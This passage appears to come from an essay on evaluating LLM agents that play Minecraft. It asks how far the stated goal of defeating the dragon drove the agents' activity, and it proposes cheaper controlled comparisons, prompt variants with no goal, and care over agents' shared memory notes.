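One hint that the objective mattered is the drop in activity after the win. The players had been writing about 100 programs an hour, but they wrote only 56 in total during the day of activity that followed. Most of their work seems to have depended on having something left to achieve. But the drop does not show how they would have behaved if they had never had a goal, or that a different goal would have produced different behaviour.

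A proper test could be shorter than 27 hours. After five and a half hours, the team had 15 ender pearls, which are needed to reach the dragon but useless for building a library. The tester could run five teams with each goal for six hours and count the pearls. The original run cost about $520 at list prices up to the win, so ten six-hour runs would cost about $1,150 if costs were spread evenly.

### What "no goal" means for a language model

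Adding runs with no goal would be harder, because an agent built on a language model always has some text to work from and can usually infer a purpose from it.

In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues wrote a version of their prompt that gave no hints about how to play NetHack well. The language model's preferences still produced an agent that played well, so the idea of good play must have come from the model.

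For the Gemini team, "no goal" could mean several things:

| Change to the instructions | What still guides the agents |
|---|---|
| Delete the paragraph about the dragon | General instructions, including one to pursue the objective |
| Replace it with "play the game" | What the model has learned about how people usually play |
| Replace it with "there is no task, do whatever you like" | The model's own tendencies, which may include stopping |

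These versions could give very different values of M(0), and none is the correct one. An agent with no task might do nothing, which would make almost any prompt seem to have a very large effect. The tester should therefore report each version separately and rely mainly on comparisons between two specific goals, such as the dragon and the library, with the rest of the instructions unchanged.

The agents' memory needs the same care. The Gemini players kept shared notes on where chests and portals were, and wrote down rules for fighting the dragon. A team that was given no goal but inherited those notes could easily work out what the previous team had been trying to do.
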